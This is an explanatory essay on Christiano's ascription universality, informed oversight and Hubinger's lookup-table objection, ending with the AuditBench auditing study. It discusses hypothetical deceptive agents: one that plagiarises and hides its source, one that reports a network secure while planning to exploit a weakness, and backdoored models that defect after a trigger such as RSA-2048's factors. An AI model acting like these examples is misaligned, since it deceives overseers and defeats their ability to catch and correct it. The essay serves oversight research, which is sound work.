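# Ascription universality: Christiano's definition and Hubinger's objection

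## Overseeing a system that may know more than its overseer

Ascription universality is a condition on AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Roughly, an overseer meets the condition if it knows everything that one could fairly say the computation it supervises knows. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it in January 2019 in a post called *Towards formalizing universality*. The condition comes from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want, and specifically from work on training and checking systems more capable than their human supervisors.

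To train a machine-learning model to do a task, a developer needs some measure of how well the model is doing. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward. The model produces an action, an overseer assigns it a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of actions that earned high numbers more likely. The rules of the board game Go determine the reward, but most useful work has no such rules, so a person has to judge how well the model did.

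*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that some tasks are too hard even for a person to judge. For example, nobody can reliably tell how good a proposed economic policy is just by looking at it. A government could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. Developers could instead train the model on something quick to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. However, a model optimized hard enough for this measure may learn to maintain a false appearance of success or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

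Two proposals from 2018 try to get around this by building an overseer stronger than an unaided human.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

In iterated amplification, a human overseer, H, gets help from X, the model being trained. For example, H might be asked what the largest risks are in a hundred-page engineering design. H doesn't need to read the whole document. Instead, H writes subquestions one at a time, a copy of X answers each, and after a fixed number of them H writes an answer to the original question. In this amplification step, H with several copies of X should do better than X alone.

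Then comes distillation. The developers train X to produce directly the answers that the slower combination of H and its assistants produced. The new X takes over as H's assistant and the cycle starts again. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post about the scheme, puts the loop in one line, with A[n] for the agent after n rounds:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the first round, X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns only to copy H's answers to easy questions. H can then split a slightly harder question into easy ones that X answers sensibly, and X learns to answer the slightly harder kind. The process repeats with progressively harder questions. If every person in such an arrangement asks ten subquestions, an answer that reflects six levels of splitting draws on the equivalent of a million people at the bottom level. Nobody has to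 assemble a million people, because X replaces the levels below at each stage.

The tree of subquestions exists only to generate training data. The finished model need not work through it, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the model may reach its answers in a totally different way, using heuristics that take the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. But the model may then rely on methods that no human in the process ever wrote down or checked.

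The experimental support from 2018 is thin. Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy tasks. In one, the model is given a rule that shuffles 64 items and must predict where a given item lands after up to 64 shuffles. This question splits easily into where the item lands after half the shuffles and where an item in that position lands after the other half. The model learned all five tasks at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program stood in for the human, and the problems were ones that a program can split mechanically. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

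To see how far the process could go in principle, we can assume that distillation works perfectly, so that each copy of X answers exactly as H with assistants would. H then consults copies of a system that itself consists of H consulting copies of the same system, and so on. This imaginary tree is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, treats it as a bound on the whole approach, in that amplification can accomplish about as much as a human overseer could by delegating to copies of the same overseer.

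It is not obvious whether that bound is high or low. Saunders suggests asking whether someone with fifteen minutes and no understanding of the material could solve a mathematics textbook problem by delegating to any number of people in the same position. If some kinds of thinking only work when one person keeps the whole problem in mind for weeks, a large tree of helpers who each work briefly may never reproduce them.

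### Debate

The other proposal, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and a human judge picks the winner based on which agent gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to dispute, rather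 than a full list of considerations about beaches, weather and the time of year.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it partly by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge limited to fast computations can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution, because the answers come with a proof that is quick to verify. The same judge watching a debate between perfect players can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that appears to be far larger and includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither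 result shows how well human judges would do on questions about policy or science, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

### The informed oversight problem

Even if one of these schemes makes the overseer smarter than the agent it is training, the overseer can still give the wrong rewards.

The usual illustration is plagiarism. An agent assigned to write original fiction copies a story from an obscure book. The overseer reads and writes better than the agent but has not searched every book ever published, so it gives the excellent story a high reward. Training then makes copying more likely. The agent needed to know only one book, but to catch it unaided, the overseer would have to compare the story with every book, and no reasonable advantage in general intelligence would make that feasible. The overseer could catch the copying if it knew one more fact, which book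 the agent used.

Sometimes the overseer can get that fact easily. If the agent looked the book up in an external library, there may be a record of the lookup. But if the agent absorbed the book during training, the text is stored somewhere in the numerical weights of a neural network. The overseer then has no record to consult and would need some way of reading the weights.

The informed oversight problem is how to reward an agent correctly when it may know things about its own actions that the overseer does not. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia-style entry from 2016, describes the problem using a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y, whose real value is U(y), and B gives A the reward B(y). B wants A to aim at U, but A will do so only if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make. B's greater strength doesn't guarantee this, because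 A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

In the entry's Sudoku example, which involves no deceit, A solves a puzzle and submits part of the solution. B must judge whether this part belongs to some complete solution. B can find complete solutions, but most of them won't match A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment is correct. In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. B cannot detect hidden messages, so it has to score all cat pictures alike, and A gets the same score if it hides one.

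A comment under the entry points out a difference between these cases that seems to me not technical, and important for the rest of the subject.

With the Sudoku, A can justify its answer by showing the complete solution, and B can encourage this with rewards. With the cat pictures, there is a short proof that a picture is bad (the hidden message itself) but no short proof that a picture is good. Plagiarism is like the cat pictures, because the copied book would prove that the agent plagiarized, but there is no short proof that it didn't. The agent also has no reason to reveal the book.

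The problem is more serious when an agent defends a computer network and its overseer rewards it whenever no attack is visible. The agent can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. Even an overseer that watches every bit crossing the network may be unable to tell which it did.

An overseer that rewards only what it understands gets a weaker agent than a less careful developer would. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to reconstruct, and an agent that learned from a lot of data may know many such actions. This rule is also hard to apply, since every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it doesn't. So the overseer seems to need every fact the agent knows that bears on whether the action is good.

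### Universality

Universality informally means having no such gaps. A universal overseer understands everything that any sufficiently simple computation knows. The plagiarising agent is one such computation. It "knows" the source of its story, at least in the sense that the book shaped what it wrote. A universal overseer would therefore know the source too, and would mark the story down. This use of "knows" is loose, and much of the later argument concerns how to make it more precise.

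The words "sufficiently simple" are there because no fixed overseer can know what every computation knows. Any overseer has seen a limited amount of data and can reason for a limited time. Someone can always run a larger computation that searches for longer or learns from data the overseer never saw, and that computation may learn facts the overseer lacks. Christiano therefore gives a more complex computation an overseer with more resources, and in some versions the overseer may also inspect the computation's inner workings. The hope is that the overseer need only be slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees. Christiano compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

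Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification "largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal". In each round of distillation, the overseer is a human working with copies of the model, and HCH is the ideal that these overseers approximate. The training algorithm searches for neural network settings that perform well, and it may find methods that no human would have thought of. If HCH can follow such methods to their conclusions, the overseer can know what the model knows. But if some methods work and humans can't understand them, however many cooperate, the model may learn things that this kind of oversight can't reveal. Developers could keep using such a method without knowing what the model does with it, or forbid it and fall behind competitors. Christiano posed HCH's universality as an open question, and doubted that the practical versions then available would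 be universal without additional mechanisms.

The literature on the idea is small. Christiano's January 2019 series consists of a main post that gives the definition and companion posts that apply it to informed oversight and other problems. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to leave room for better definitions later. Evan Hubinger's short post *Nuances with ascription universality* (12 February 2019) mainly argues that someone who looks for beliefs only in a system's internal reasoning can miss danger that came from its training. Rohin Shah devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, to Christiano's series in January 2020, and Adam Shimi published a longer exposition, *Universality Unwrapped*, that August.

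## What it means for one system to know everything another knows

To say that an overseer knows everything an agent knows, we need a way to compare what the two know. The overseer has to keep up with the agent's conclusions, and comparing their data isn't enough because two systems can draw different conclusions from the same data. Christiano had no definition of knowledge or justified belief, so *Towards formalizing universality* compares beliefs instead.

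A set of beliefs here is an infinite table of numbers that gives the believer's expected value for each quantity X. If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, this value is the probability the believer assigns to the statement. The notation 𝔼¹[X] means the entry for X in the table 𝔼¹.

We can't require 𝔼¹'s entry to be closer to the truth than 𝔼²'s for every X before calling 𝔼¹ better informed. That standard is unattainable, because learning nearly any true fact makes the entry for some X less accurate. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and Nora has an instrument that reports the result correctly 90% of the time. Nora gives 90% to whatever it shows, while someone with no instrument stays at 50%. One time in ten the instrument is wrong, and Nora ends up further from the truth than the person who knows nothing, even though she reasoned correctly from a true fact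 about what the instrument showed.

### Dominance

Christiano's alternative is to judge the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of some observer, usually us, whose own expectations are 𝔼. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² with respect to 𝔼 if the following equation holds, whichever bounded quantity X and "nice" property Φ we choose:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is some fact about the two tables, such as "𝔼¹ gives rain more than 80% and 𝔼² gives it less than 30%". The vertical bar means "given that". After learning this fact, the left side is what we would expect X to be, and the right side is what we would expect 𝔼¹'s estimate of X to be. The two sides must be equal for every such fact. For example, if we learn that 𝔼¹ puts X near x and 𝔼² puts it near y, we should expect X to be near x. A bounded X always lies between two fixed limits, so its expectation can't be infinite.

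To see how demanding this is, suppose Omar has a different instrument that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of those of Nora's instrument. Let X be 1 if the coin landed heads. We know how reliable both instruments are but haven't seen either reading.

If we learn only that Nora's estimate is 0.9, we also expect 0.9, and the equation holds. But suppose we also learn that Omar's estimate is 0.2. If the coin landed heads, Nora's instrument was right and Omar's was wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If it landed tails, the reverse happened, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Heads and tails were equally likely to begin with, so the probability of heads is now 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The left side of the equation is 0.69 and the right side is 0.9. Nora is more accurate than Omar but doesn't dominate him, because he has information that she lacks. When both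 instruments show heads, the probability of heads is about 0.97, which is higher than her estimate of 0.9.

If Nora reads Omar's instrument too, she will say 0.69 or 0.97 herself in these two cases. Omar's estimate then adds no information that she hasn't already used, so she dominates him on questions about the coin. If Omar also reads both instruments, he dominates her too, so dominance means something like "at least as well informed".

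The overseer of the plagiarising agent is in the position Nora was in at first. If we learned that the overseer thinks a story is probably original, but that the agent's own processing traces it to a particular book, we would believe the agent over the overseer.

Besides comparing 𝔼¹ with 𝔼², the equation requires us to trust 𝔼¹. If we learn that 𝔼¹[X] is close to 0.7, our own expectation of X must also be about 0.7, whatever we thought before. Christiano doesn't consider this a big defect, since universality requires that trust anyway.

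### "Nice" properties and self-reference

Christiano calls a property "nice" if, roughly, it is simple to define and "open in the product topology". A property Φ is open if, whenever it is true, we could confirm it by reading finitely many entries of the two tables, each to finitely many decimal places. For example, "Nora's estimate is between 0.85 and 0.95" is open, but "Nora's estimate is exactly 0.9" is not, because however many digits we read, the next one might differ.

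Christiano doesn't say why Φ should also be simple to define. I suspect a complicated Φ could add information about something other than the two tables. For example, if we learned that "𝔼¹ puts X above one half if and only if a certain hard theorem is true", we might learn something about the theorem that neither believer knew.

The condition gets tricky when X depends on what 𝔼¹ or 𝔼² believes. The following example is not from Christiano's post. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's beliefs, and let X be 1 if an agent plagiarises and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent can read the overseer's beliefs and plagiarises exactly when the overseer gives plagiarism a probability below one half. Any estimate below one half then makes X equal to 1, and any other estimate makes it 0, so no estimate can be right.

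We can't trust the overseer on this question even if Φ has to be open. If we think 𝔼¹[X] might be below one half, we can take Φ to be the fact that 𝔼¹[X] is below one half. Given Φ, we expect X to be 1 but the overseer's estimate to be less than one half, so the equation fails. If we are sure that 𝔼¹[X] is at least one half, we expect X to be 0, and the equation fails even before we learn anything.

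The trouble comes from the sudden jump at one half. Suppose instead that X is the fraction of the story that the agent copies, and that the agent always copies 1 − 𝔼¹[X] of it. If the overseer says one half, the agent copies half, and the overseer is right. More generally, if X stays between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the overseer's estimate, there is some estimate that will be correct if the overseer gives it. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore calls continuity the minimum plausible condition for avoiding a paradox, but leaves open whether it is exactly the right one. As far as I can tell, restricting Φ alone isn't enough, and the definition also needs to limit which X it covers. That limit would be a real loss, since an agent that acts only when it expects to get away with it behaves a lot like the first example.

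### From dominance to universality

To compare an overseer with a computation, we need a way to fill in a table of beliefs for each. For the overseer A, Christiano asks it questions in some fixed language L, such as English with compound terms of any length. If A answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, we take that to be its belief. A computation C may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so we consider every reasonable procedure for inferring its beliefs, though which procedures are reasonable is a large separate question.

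A epistemically dominates C if the beliefs that A states dominate the beliefs that any of these procedures ascribes to C. No fixed overseer can epistemically dominate every C, so we write A[C] for the overseer whose resources, and in some versions information, are suited to C. The family of overseers A[C] is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C. Both definitions are relative to the viewpoint 𝔼 and the language L.

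Christiano was aiming for results in which an overseer with a budget of kn dominates a similar system with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Hubinger's slightly different wording compares a system's explicit beliefs with any other beliefs one could ascribe to the same system, which makes universality a kind of honesty.

It may still seem hopeless to require A to know everything that every computation knows. For example, one tiny program prints that P equals NP, and another prints that it doesn't. One of them is right, so A would seem to need the answer to the most famous open question in complexity theory.

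An overseer that dominates one computation may not dominate another that produces an identical table, because dominance also depends on how a computation arrives at its beliefs. Suppose one program calculates the millionth digit of π, and someone has typed the same digit into another program as a guess. If we don't know the digit, we expect the calculation to be right but give the guess a 10% chance of being right. The guess states its digit with certainty, so for the guess the left side of the equation is 0.1 and the right side is 1. An overseer that gives each digit a 10% chance does as well as we could ask against the guess, but not against the calculation.

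Christiano argues that we often trust methods we don't understand because they have worked. If we didn't, A could ignore beliefs that C reached by such methods, which might make the condition too easy to meet. Suppose C searches for a simple program that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs it on a new image. We may have no idea how the program works, but its success on the training images gives us some confidence in it. The program may also have beliefs that go beyond the label, for example that the image contains a kind of curve common in pictures of dogs. If the program's success gives us reason to believe such things, A has to know them too.

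### Applying dominance to informed oversight

Dominance gives a fairly short answer to the informed oversight problem. Let U(a) be the true value of action a, and let the overseer's reward for a be its best estimate of that value, 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)]. The agent can do a₁ or a₂ and picks the one with the higher reward, say a₁.

Let Φ be the fact that 𝔼ᴬ[U(a₁)] is greater than 𝔼ᴬ[U(a₂)], together with anything else we have learned about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs. If the overseer dominates the agent, we can apply the equation once to each action:

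𝔼[U(a₁) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[U(a₁)] | Φ] > 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[U(a₂)] | Φ] = 𝔼[U(a₂) | Φ]

The two equalities come from dominance, and the inequality in the middle holds because, given Φ, we know the overseer rates a₁ higher. So we also expect a₁ to be better.

If the overseer dominates the agent, nothing we could learn about the agent's beliefs would make us prefer a₂ to a₁. An overseer that is only accurate on average does not guarantee this. The agent chose a₁ using whatever it knew, and learning what it knew might change our minds about a₁.

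An example on Arbital shows how demanding this can be. The agent chooses a string x, puts 111 in front of it and submits the SHA-256 hash of the result. SHA-256 is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The overseer wants outputs made this way but can't recognise them. To dominate the agent, it would have to know that the output came from such a string, and a moderately faster computer wouldn't be enough to work that out. It has to learn this from the agent or by watching the agent work. The entry considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, but notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

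The derivation makes several assumptions besides dominance:

- The agent actually picks the action with the higher reward. Training may not achieve this, and an agent that did so throughout training may stop when it meets unfamiliar situations.
- The overseer reports its honest estimate of U, and "how good is this action?" is a question that it can understand and answer in L.
- U is bounded, and it doesn't depend on the overseer's estimates in the paradoxical way described above.

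The conclusion is also only comparative. If both actions are terrible, the agent will do the less terrible one.

### Whose expectations?

The derivation shows only that *we expect* a₁ to be better, not that it is better, and one could reasonably ask why that is enough.

Christiano defends the condition by arguing that people work on AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad, so a technique that removes those reasons has dealt with the problem that motivated the work. Suppose C proposes a computer design with a backdoor that would let an attacker take over. If the backdoor would work, A[C] knows about it. If C is plotting something that A[C] can't detect, then from our viewpoint the plot is no evidence that anything bad will happen. C may still succeed by luck, for example by acting on an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that turns out to be true. Someone who tries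 enough computations may also find one that tricks A[C], so Christiano applies the condition to the whole process, including the search.

Because of Φ, this defence requires our expectation to hold even after we learn any nice fact about what A[C] and C believe. So however closely we studied their beliefs, we shouldn't find anything that convinced us C was about to succeed. This condition is much stronger than requiring only that people can't see the danger, which would be a terrible standard.

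I think this answers only part of the worry, because 𝔼 can be wrong in ways that no such fact would correct. In the coin example, suppose we are mistakenly certain that Omar's instrument is broken and shows heads or tails at random. From our viewpoint, Nora now dominates Omar without looking at his instrument. When they disagree, we will accept her 0.9, although the right answer is 0.69. Learning more about their estimates won't help, because we are already certain that Omar's carry no information.

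A different problem arises when the observer knows a lot. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* asked what happens if X is a random number the observer has just thought up. The observer knows X and 𝔼¹ doesn't, so the equation fails. For 𝔼¹ to dominate anything, it has to know every fact the observer knows, however irrelevant. From Christiano's viewpoint, a debate that he judges might be universal, but a debate that Alice judges can be universal only if he believes she knows everything he knows. In practice, a company's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, but users with different beliefs might not agree.

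The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

That is, once we know 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, no other fact about the two sets of beliefs should change our own estimate. We no longer have to agree with 𝔼¹. The condition therefore works for the random number, since we already know it and learn nothing from either set of beliefs.

The reply was a counterexample. Let Y be a bit that the observer knows and 𝔼¹ doesn't, let Z[0] and Z[1] be two quantities that 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² know and the observer doesn't, and let X = Z[Y]. For instance, a driver knows which of two bridges is on the route, and the traffic office knows that the north bridge is closed and the south bridge is open. X is whether the bridge on the route is open. The office doesn't know the route, so it gives X a probability of 50%. If the driver hears only this, and the two bridges were equally likely to be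 open, the driver's probability is also 50%. But if the driver then learns what the office believes about the south bridge, and the route goes south, the driver's probability rises to 100%. So the weaker condition fails too, because the office doesn't know Y, even though it knows everything that 𝔼² knows.

This matters for HCH because designers may want to show each human only short, simple inputs, in case strange or elaborate ones lead people to behave badly. People can use some of their knowledge only when they can look at something large. Restricting their inputs removes this know-how, so the restricted HCH can't be universal from our full viewpoint, even if the restriction does no harm that we care about. We would have to judge it from a viewpoint that lacks the same know-how, and then ask why we should care about expectations formed from that viewpoint.

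Christiano answered in the comments with an example from chemistry. Suppose someone convinced you that you would expect an AI to do well if you didn't know much chemistry. Christiano thinks "you should be pretty happy". The AI might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but you probably don't have a safety problem overall. He also said that such reasoning was needed only because the definition was deficient, and he expected the definition to change before anyone had to rely on it.

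I find the chemistry example reassuring mainly because chemistry has little to do with why people worry about AI deceiving its overseers. I would be much less reassured to hear that you would expect the AI to do well if you didn't know much about manipulation. We would have to judge from our full viewpoint whether the know-how that restricted inputs remove is more like chemistry or more like manipulation, and the definition gives no method for doing so.

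## Which beliefs count, and Hubinger's lookup table

An overseer has to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to a computation, so the definition depends heavily on which procedures count as reasonable. *Towards formalizing universality* mainly gives a list of examples, and Christiano describes this as the most informal step in the definition.

### Reading beliefs off a computation

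The simplest way to ascribe beliefs to C is to give it a question in some encoding. We can take its answer as its belief, or work out what it would have to believe about unseen facts to answer as it did.

We can also treat C as trying to achieve something. If we assume that a chess program wants to win, we can infer some of its beliefs from the move it makes in a given position. For example, we might conclude that it expects Black to win a certain line of play, or that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is one turn gained or lost).

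Another procedure ascribes beliefs to C based on how its output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then we can say the program "knows" that 113327 is prime. But 113327 couldn't have been composite, so it is unclear what "would have" means here, and Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this procedure precise.

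We can apply any of these procedures to part of a computation, or to its behaviour under particular conditions. If a system gives different answers in English and Spanish, we can ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it for each language. If one part of a program arranges data efficiently in memory, we can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

The procedures often give different results. If we assume that the chess program wants to win, we learn what it believes about chess, but if we assume that it wants to pass for a human player, we learn what it believes about humans. Christiano counts all reasonable procedures rather than choosing one, and doubts that there is a unique answer even to what a human "really" believes. Nobody has to carry out the procedures, since they are used only to define what the overseer must know.

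A procedure is "reasonable" if it doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question will correctly say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing the theorem. Christiano gives only examples, not a general test, and some cases are unclear, such as a program that simulates Alice and Bob in a room atom by atom. The positions of the atoms may settle whether Alice is angry with Bob, but inferring her anger from those positions could well be most of the work. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure does ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program.

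A commenter on the post objected that we can't deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how it is irrational. Suppose the chess program gives away its queen. The move fits a program that didn't see the capture, one that saw it and wants to lose, or one that saw it and wants to win but is bad at acting on what it sees. The commenter had found the same problem with deducing preferences from behaviour, and had argued that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve it. On this view we are "prescribing" beliefs to the program, because our interpretation determines what it believes.

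Christiano effectively replied in a different thread, where someone had asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. We can say that the program has beliefs about addition, or about which operations will please God. Ascribing such beliefs doesn't make the program harder to dominate unless the program does real work that makes them accurate.

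The dominance equation shows why. If we make up the program's beliefs ourselves, learning them gives us no new information. The equation then requires only that we trust the overseer, which it required anyway.

So counting extra procedures does little harm, as long as none of them does the hard reasoning itself. Leaving one out is more dangerous, because if only that procedure would reveal a harmful plan, an overseer can meet the condition without knowing about the plan. Hubinger's objection is about this kind of omission.

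### Hubinger's definition and the streetlight

Hubinger uses a definition that involves only one system, whose explicit beliefs must contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. Christiano's definition compares an overseer with every computation.

In October 2019, a reader puzzled by the difference posted the question *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* The reader's example was a streetlight with a light sensor, which "believes" that it is dark outside when its lamp is on. We can't ascribe any more informative belief to it, so it seems to satisfy Hubinger's definition. But it would be useless as an overseer, and it fails Christiano's definition because it knows almost nothing that other computations know.

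The reader's best guess was that Hubinger's definition describes the computation being overseen, which seems largely right. If an agent's explicit beliefs contain everything we could ascribe to it, an overseer that reads and understands them is in a good position to dominate the agent. For example, a plagiarising agent that met Hubinger's condition would tell the overseer which book it had copied.

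The two definitions are also nearly equivalent when the overseer and the computation are the same system. "A epistemically dominates A" means that A's stated beliefs are at least as good as any others we could ascribe to A. But dominance also requires us to trust A about every quantity, and a streetlight has no beliefs about most of them.

Christiano commented that Hubinger's version "is probably a better approach in the long run", though a little harder to use in some arguments. He expected the right definition to work both for informed oversight and for keeping HCH itself secure. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, was already calling a similar property "belief closure" at OpenAI.

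### The lookup table

Hubinger's argument starts with a system that deceives its programmers. Suppose a company asks an AI system to check the security of its network. The system finds a weakness, plans to exploit it later, and reports that the network is secure. It fails Hubinger's test because its report leaves out the information in its internal reasoning about the weakness and the plan.

Suppose we replace the system with an enormous table that lists the system's output for every possible input. The table produces the same false report, so using it is just as dangerous. But the table doesn't reason, so if we look for beliefs only in a system's internal cognition, we find none that conflict with the report and may wrongly conclude that the table is safe.

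Training involves a great deal of optimization that the trained model need not repeat. So although nobody expects developers to deploy a giant lookup table, a model could work somewhat like one, containing no plan but still being unsafe because training gave it unsafe responses. Hubinger thinks this could realistically happen through distillation, when a powerful amplified system trains a faster model. Researchers could then make every part of the trained model transparent and still miss the danger, unless they could also see into the training process.

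The argument depends on looking only at internal cognition, but several of the procedures on Christiano's list use only inputs and outputs, which are the same for the table and the original. If we can explain the original's reports by supposing that it wants to keep the weakness open, the same explanation fits the table. In practice, though, we might never think of that explanation, since most of the reports may be accurate and many other explanations will fit them.

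The primality example is less clear-cut. Suppose someone runs the program on a million numbers and stores the results in a table, so that the row for 113327 contains a 1. If that number had been composite, the row would still contain a 1 if we hold the finished table fixed, but it would contain a 0 if we also consider the program that filled in the table. So under this procedure, the table counts as having knowledge only if we consider how it was made.

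This choice remains even if we avoid the word "belief." Maggie Hayes tried to avoid it in *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), a post written with Hubinger as mentor. Hayes argues that Christiano uses the word for several different things and that people ordinarily mean something else by it. Hayes replaces a system's beliefs with a list of intelligible facts about the world that determine its actions. These facts must be causally related to the actions, which excludes irrelevant ones, but Hayes doesn't supply the theory of causation this requires. In the network example, we would need such a theory to decide whether the weakness shaped the table's report or only the report that the table copies.

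Christiano replied to Hubinger that the table really is easy to dominate, and that we can ignore any malicious thinking that went into its design when we check for dominance. The training process that produced the table may be hard to dominate, and we should worry about that process instead. This fits Christiano's earlier distinction between calculating an answer and storing it.

The original post already had examples of this type. In the image-labelling example, the search for a program is part of C. One practical overseer the post suggests is a debate in which the debaters share weights and activations with a neural network throughout its training. Hubinger also thought the definition could easily be repaired by counting the beliefs of any systems that helped create the one we are checking. So Christiano and Hubinger hardly disagree about what the definition should cover.

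The repair could require a lot of computation. Training a model generally takes far more computation than running it, and if C includes the training, the overseer needs to be somewhat more powerful than the whole training run. The overseer may also need access to that run. A company that trains its own model can save copies during training, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights is in much the same position as someone given only the lookup table.

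Hubinger later put even more weight on training. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes between inspecting a trained model and understanding why its features developed. Researchers had made some progress on the latter, such as finding that language models change abruptly early in training, when they develop components that continue repeated patterns. (If B followed A earlier in the text, these components predict B after the next A.) Hubinger suspects that we may be able to rule out danger in a deceptive model only by understanding how it was trained. Such a model might learn to think in ways that inspection tools miss, but developers who understood its training well enough might see it planning to do this. This reason differs from the one Hubinger gave in 2019, because the deceptive model has a plan and hides it, while the lookup table has none.

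### Behaviour that nobody can trigger in training

Even an overseer that dominates the whole training process doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Christiano's example, from a companion post on worst-case guarantees, is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody had factored it when Christiano wrote, but someone might well publish the factors one day.

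The informed oversight argument doesn't help, because it concerns the model's actions in training, which are all good. A universal overseer knows whatever the model knows at the time, and rightly gives it a high reward. The model can't really be said to "know" during training that it will defect. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, another post by Hubinger, points out that the trigger could be much more ordinary, such as a date later than any in the training data.

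One response is adversarial training, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the first behave unacceptably. Training then penalises the first model for that behaviour. But the second model would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the bad input, even if it understood the first perfectly.

Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without having to construct it. For example, the adversary could propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer would judge whether the model would behave unacceptably on such an input. Christiano calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. If there is any pseudo-input on which the model would behave unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one fairly easily. The model must also be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs fairly easily. This rules out "an input that makes the model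 kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on it. The standard of acceptability is deliberately low, and a model that makes an honest mistake or does nothing useful still meets it.

Hubinger's version allows any description but weights the penalty by how likely the description is to come true. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the described factors will appear after deployment, and a 90% chance that the model will misbehave if they do. The penalty is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the description is "an input that makes the model kill everyone", the probability of misbehavior given that input is 1, but for a safe model the probability that such an input appears is close to 0, so the penalty is tiny.

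Nobody can check the overseer's 90% estimate by running the model on the factors, so the overseer has to understand the model well enough to predict what it would do. Hubinger concludes that the overseer must know more about the model than the model does, but need not know more about everything. A record of the model's training would also help, especially if the model has learned to predict the overseer's judgements and misbehaves only when it expects the overseer to miss it.

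### What auditors can find in a trained model

To test how much a finished model reveals, researchers have begun training hidden behaviours into models and then looking for them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights are public. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it further to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

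Some of the models learned their behaviour through a form of distillation, from chat transcripts in which another model acted it out. Others learned it from fictional reports describing it. The models were also trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With the weaker method, tools that read or altered a model's internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the report-trained models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on the transcript-trained models. With the stronger method, agents that had these tools did slightly worse than agents that could only chat with the model.

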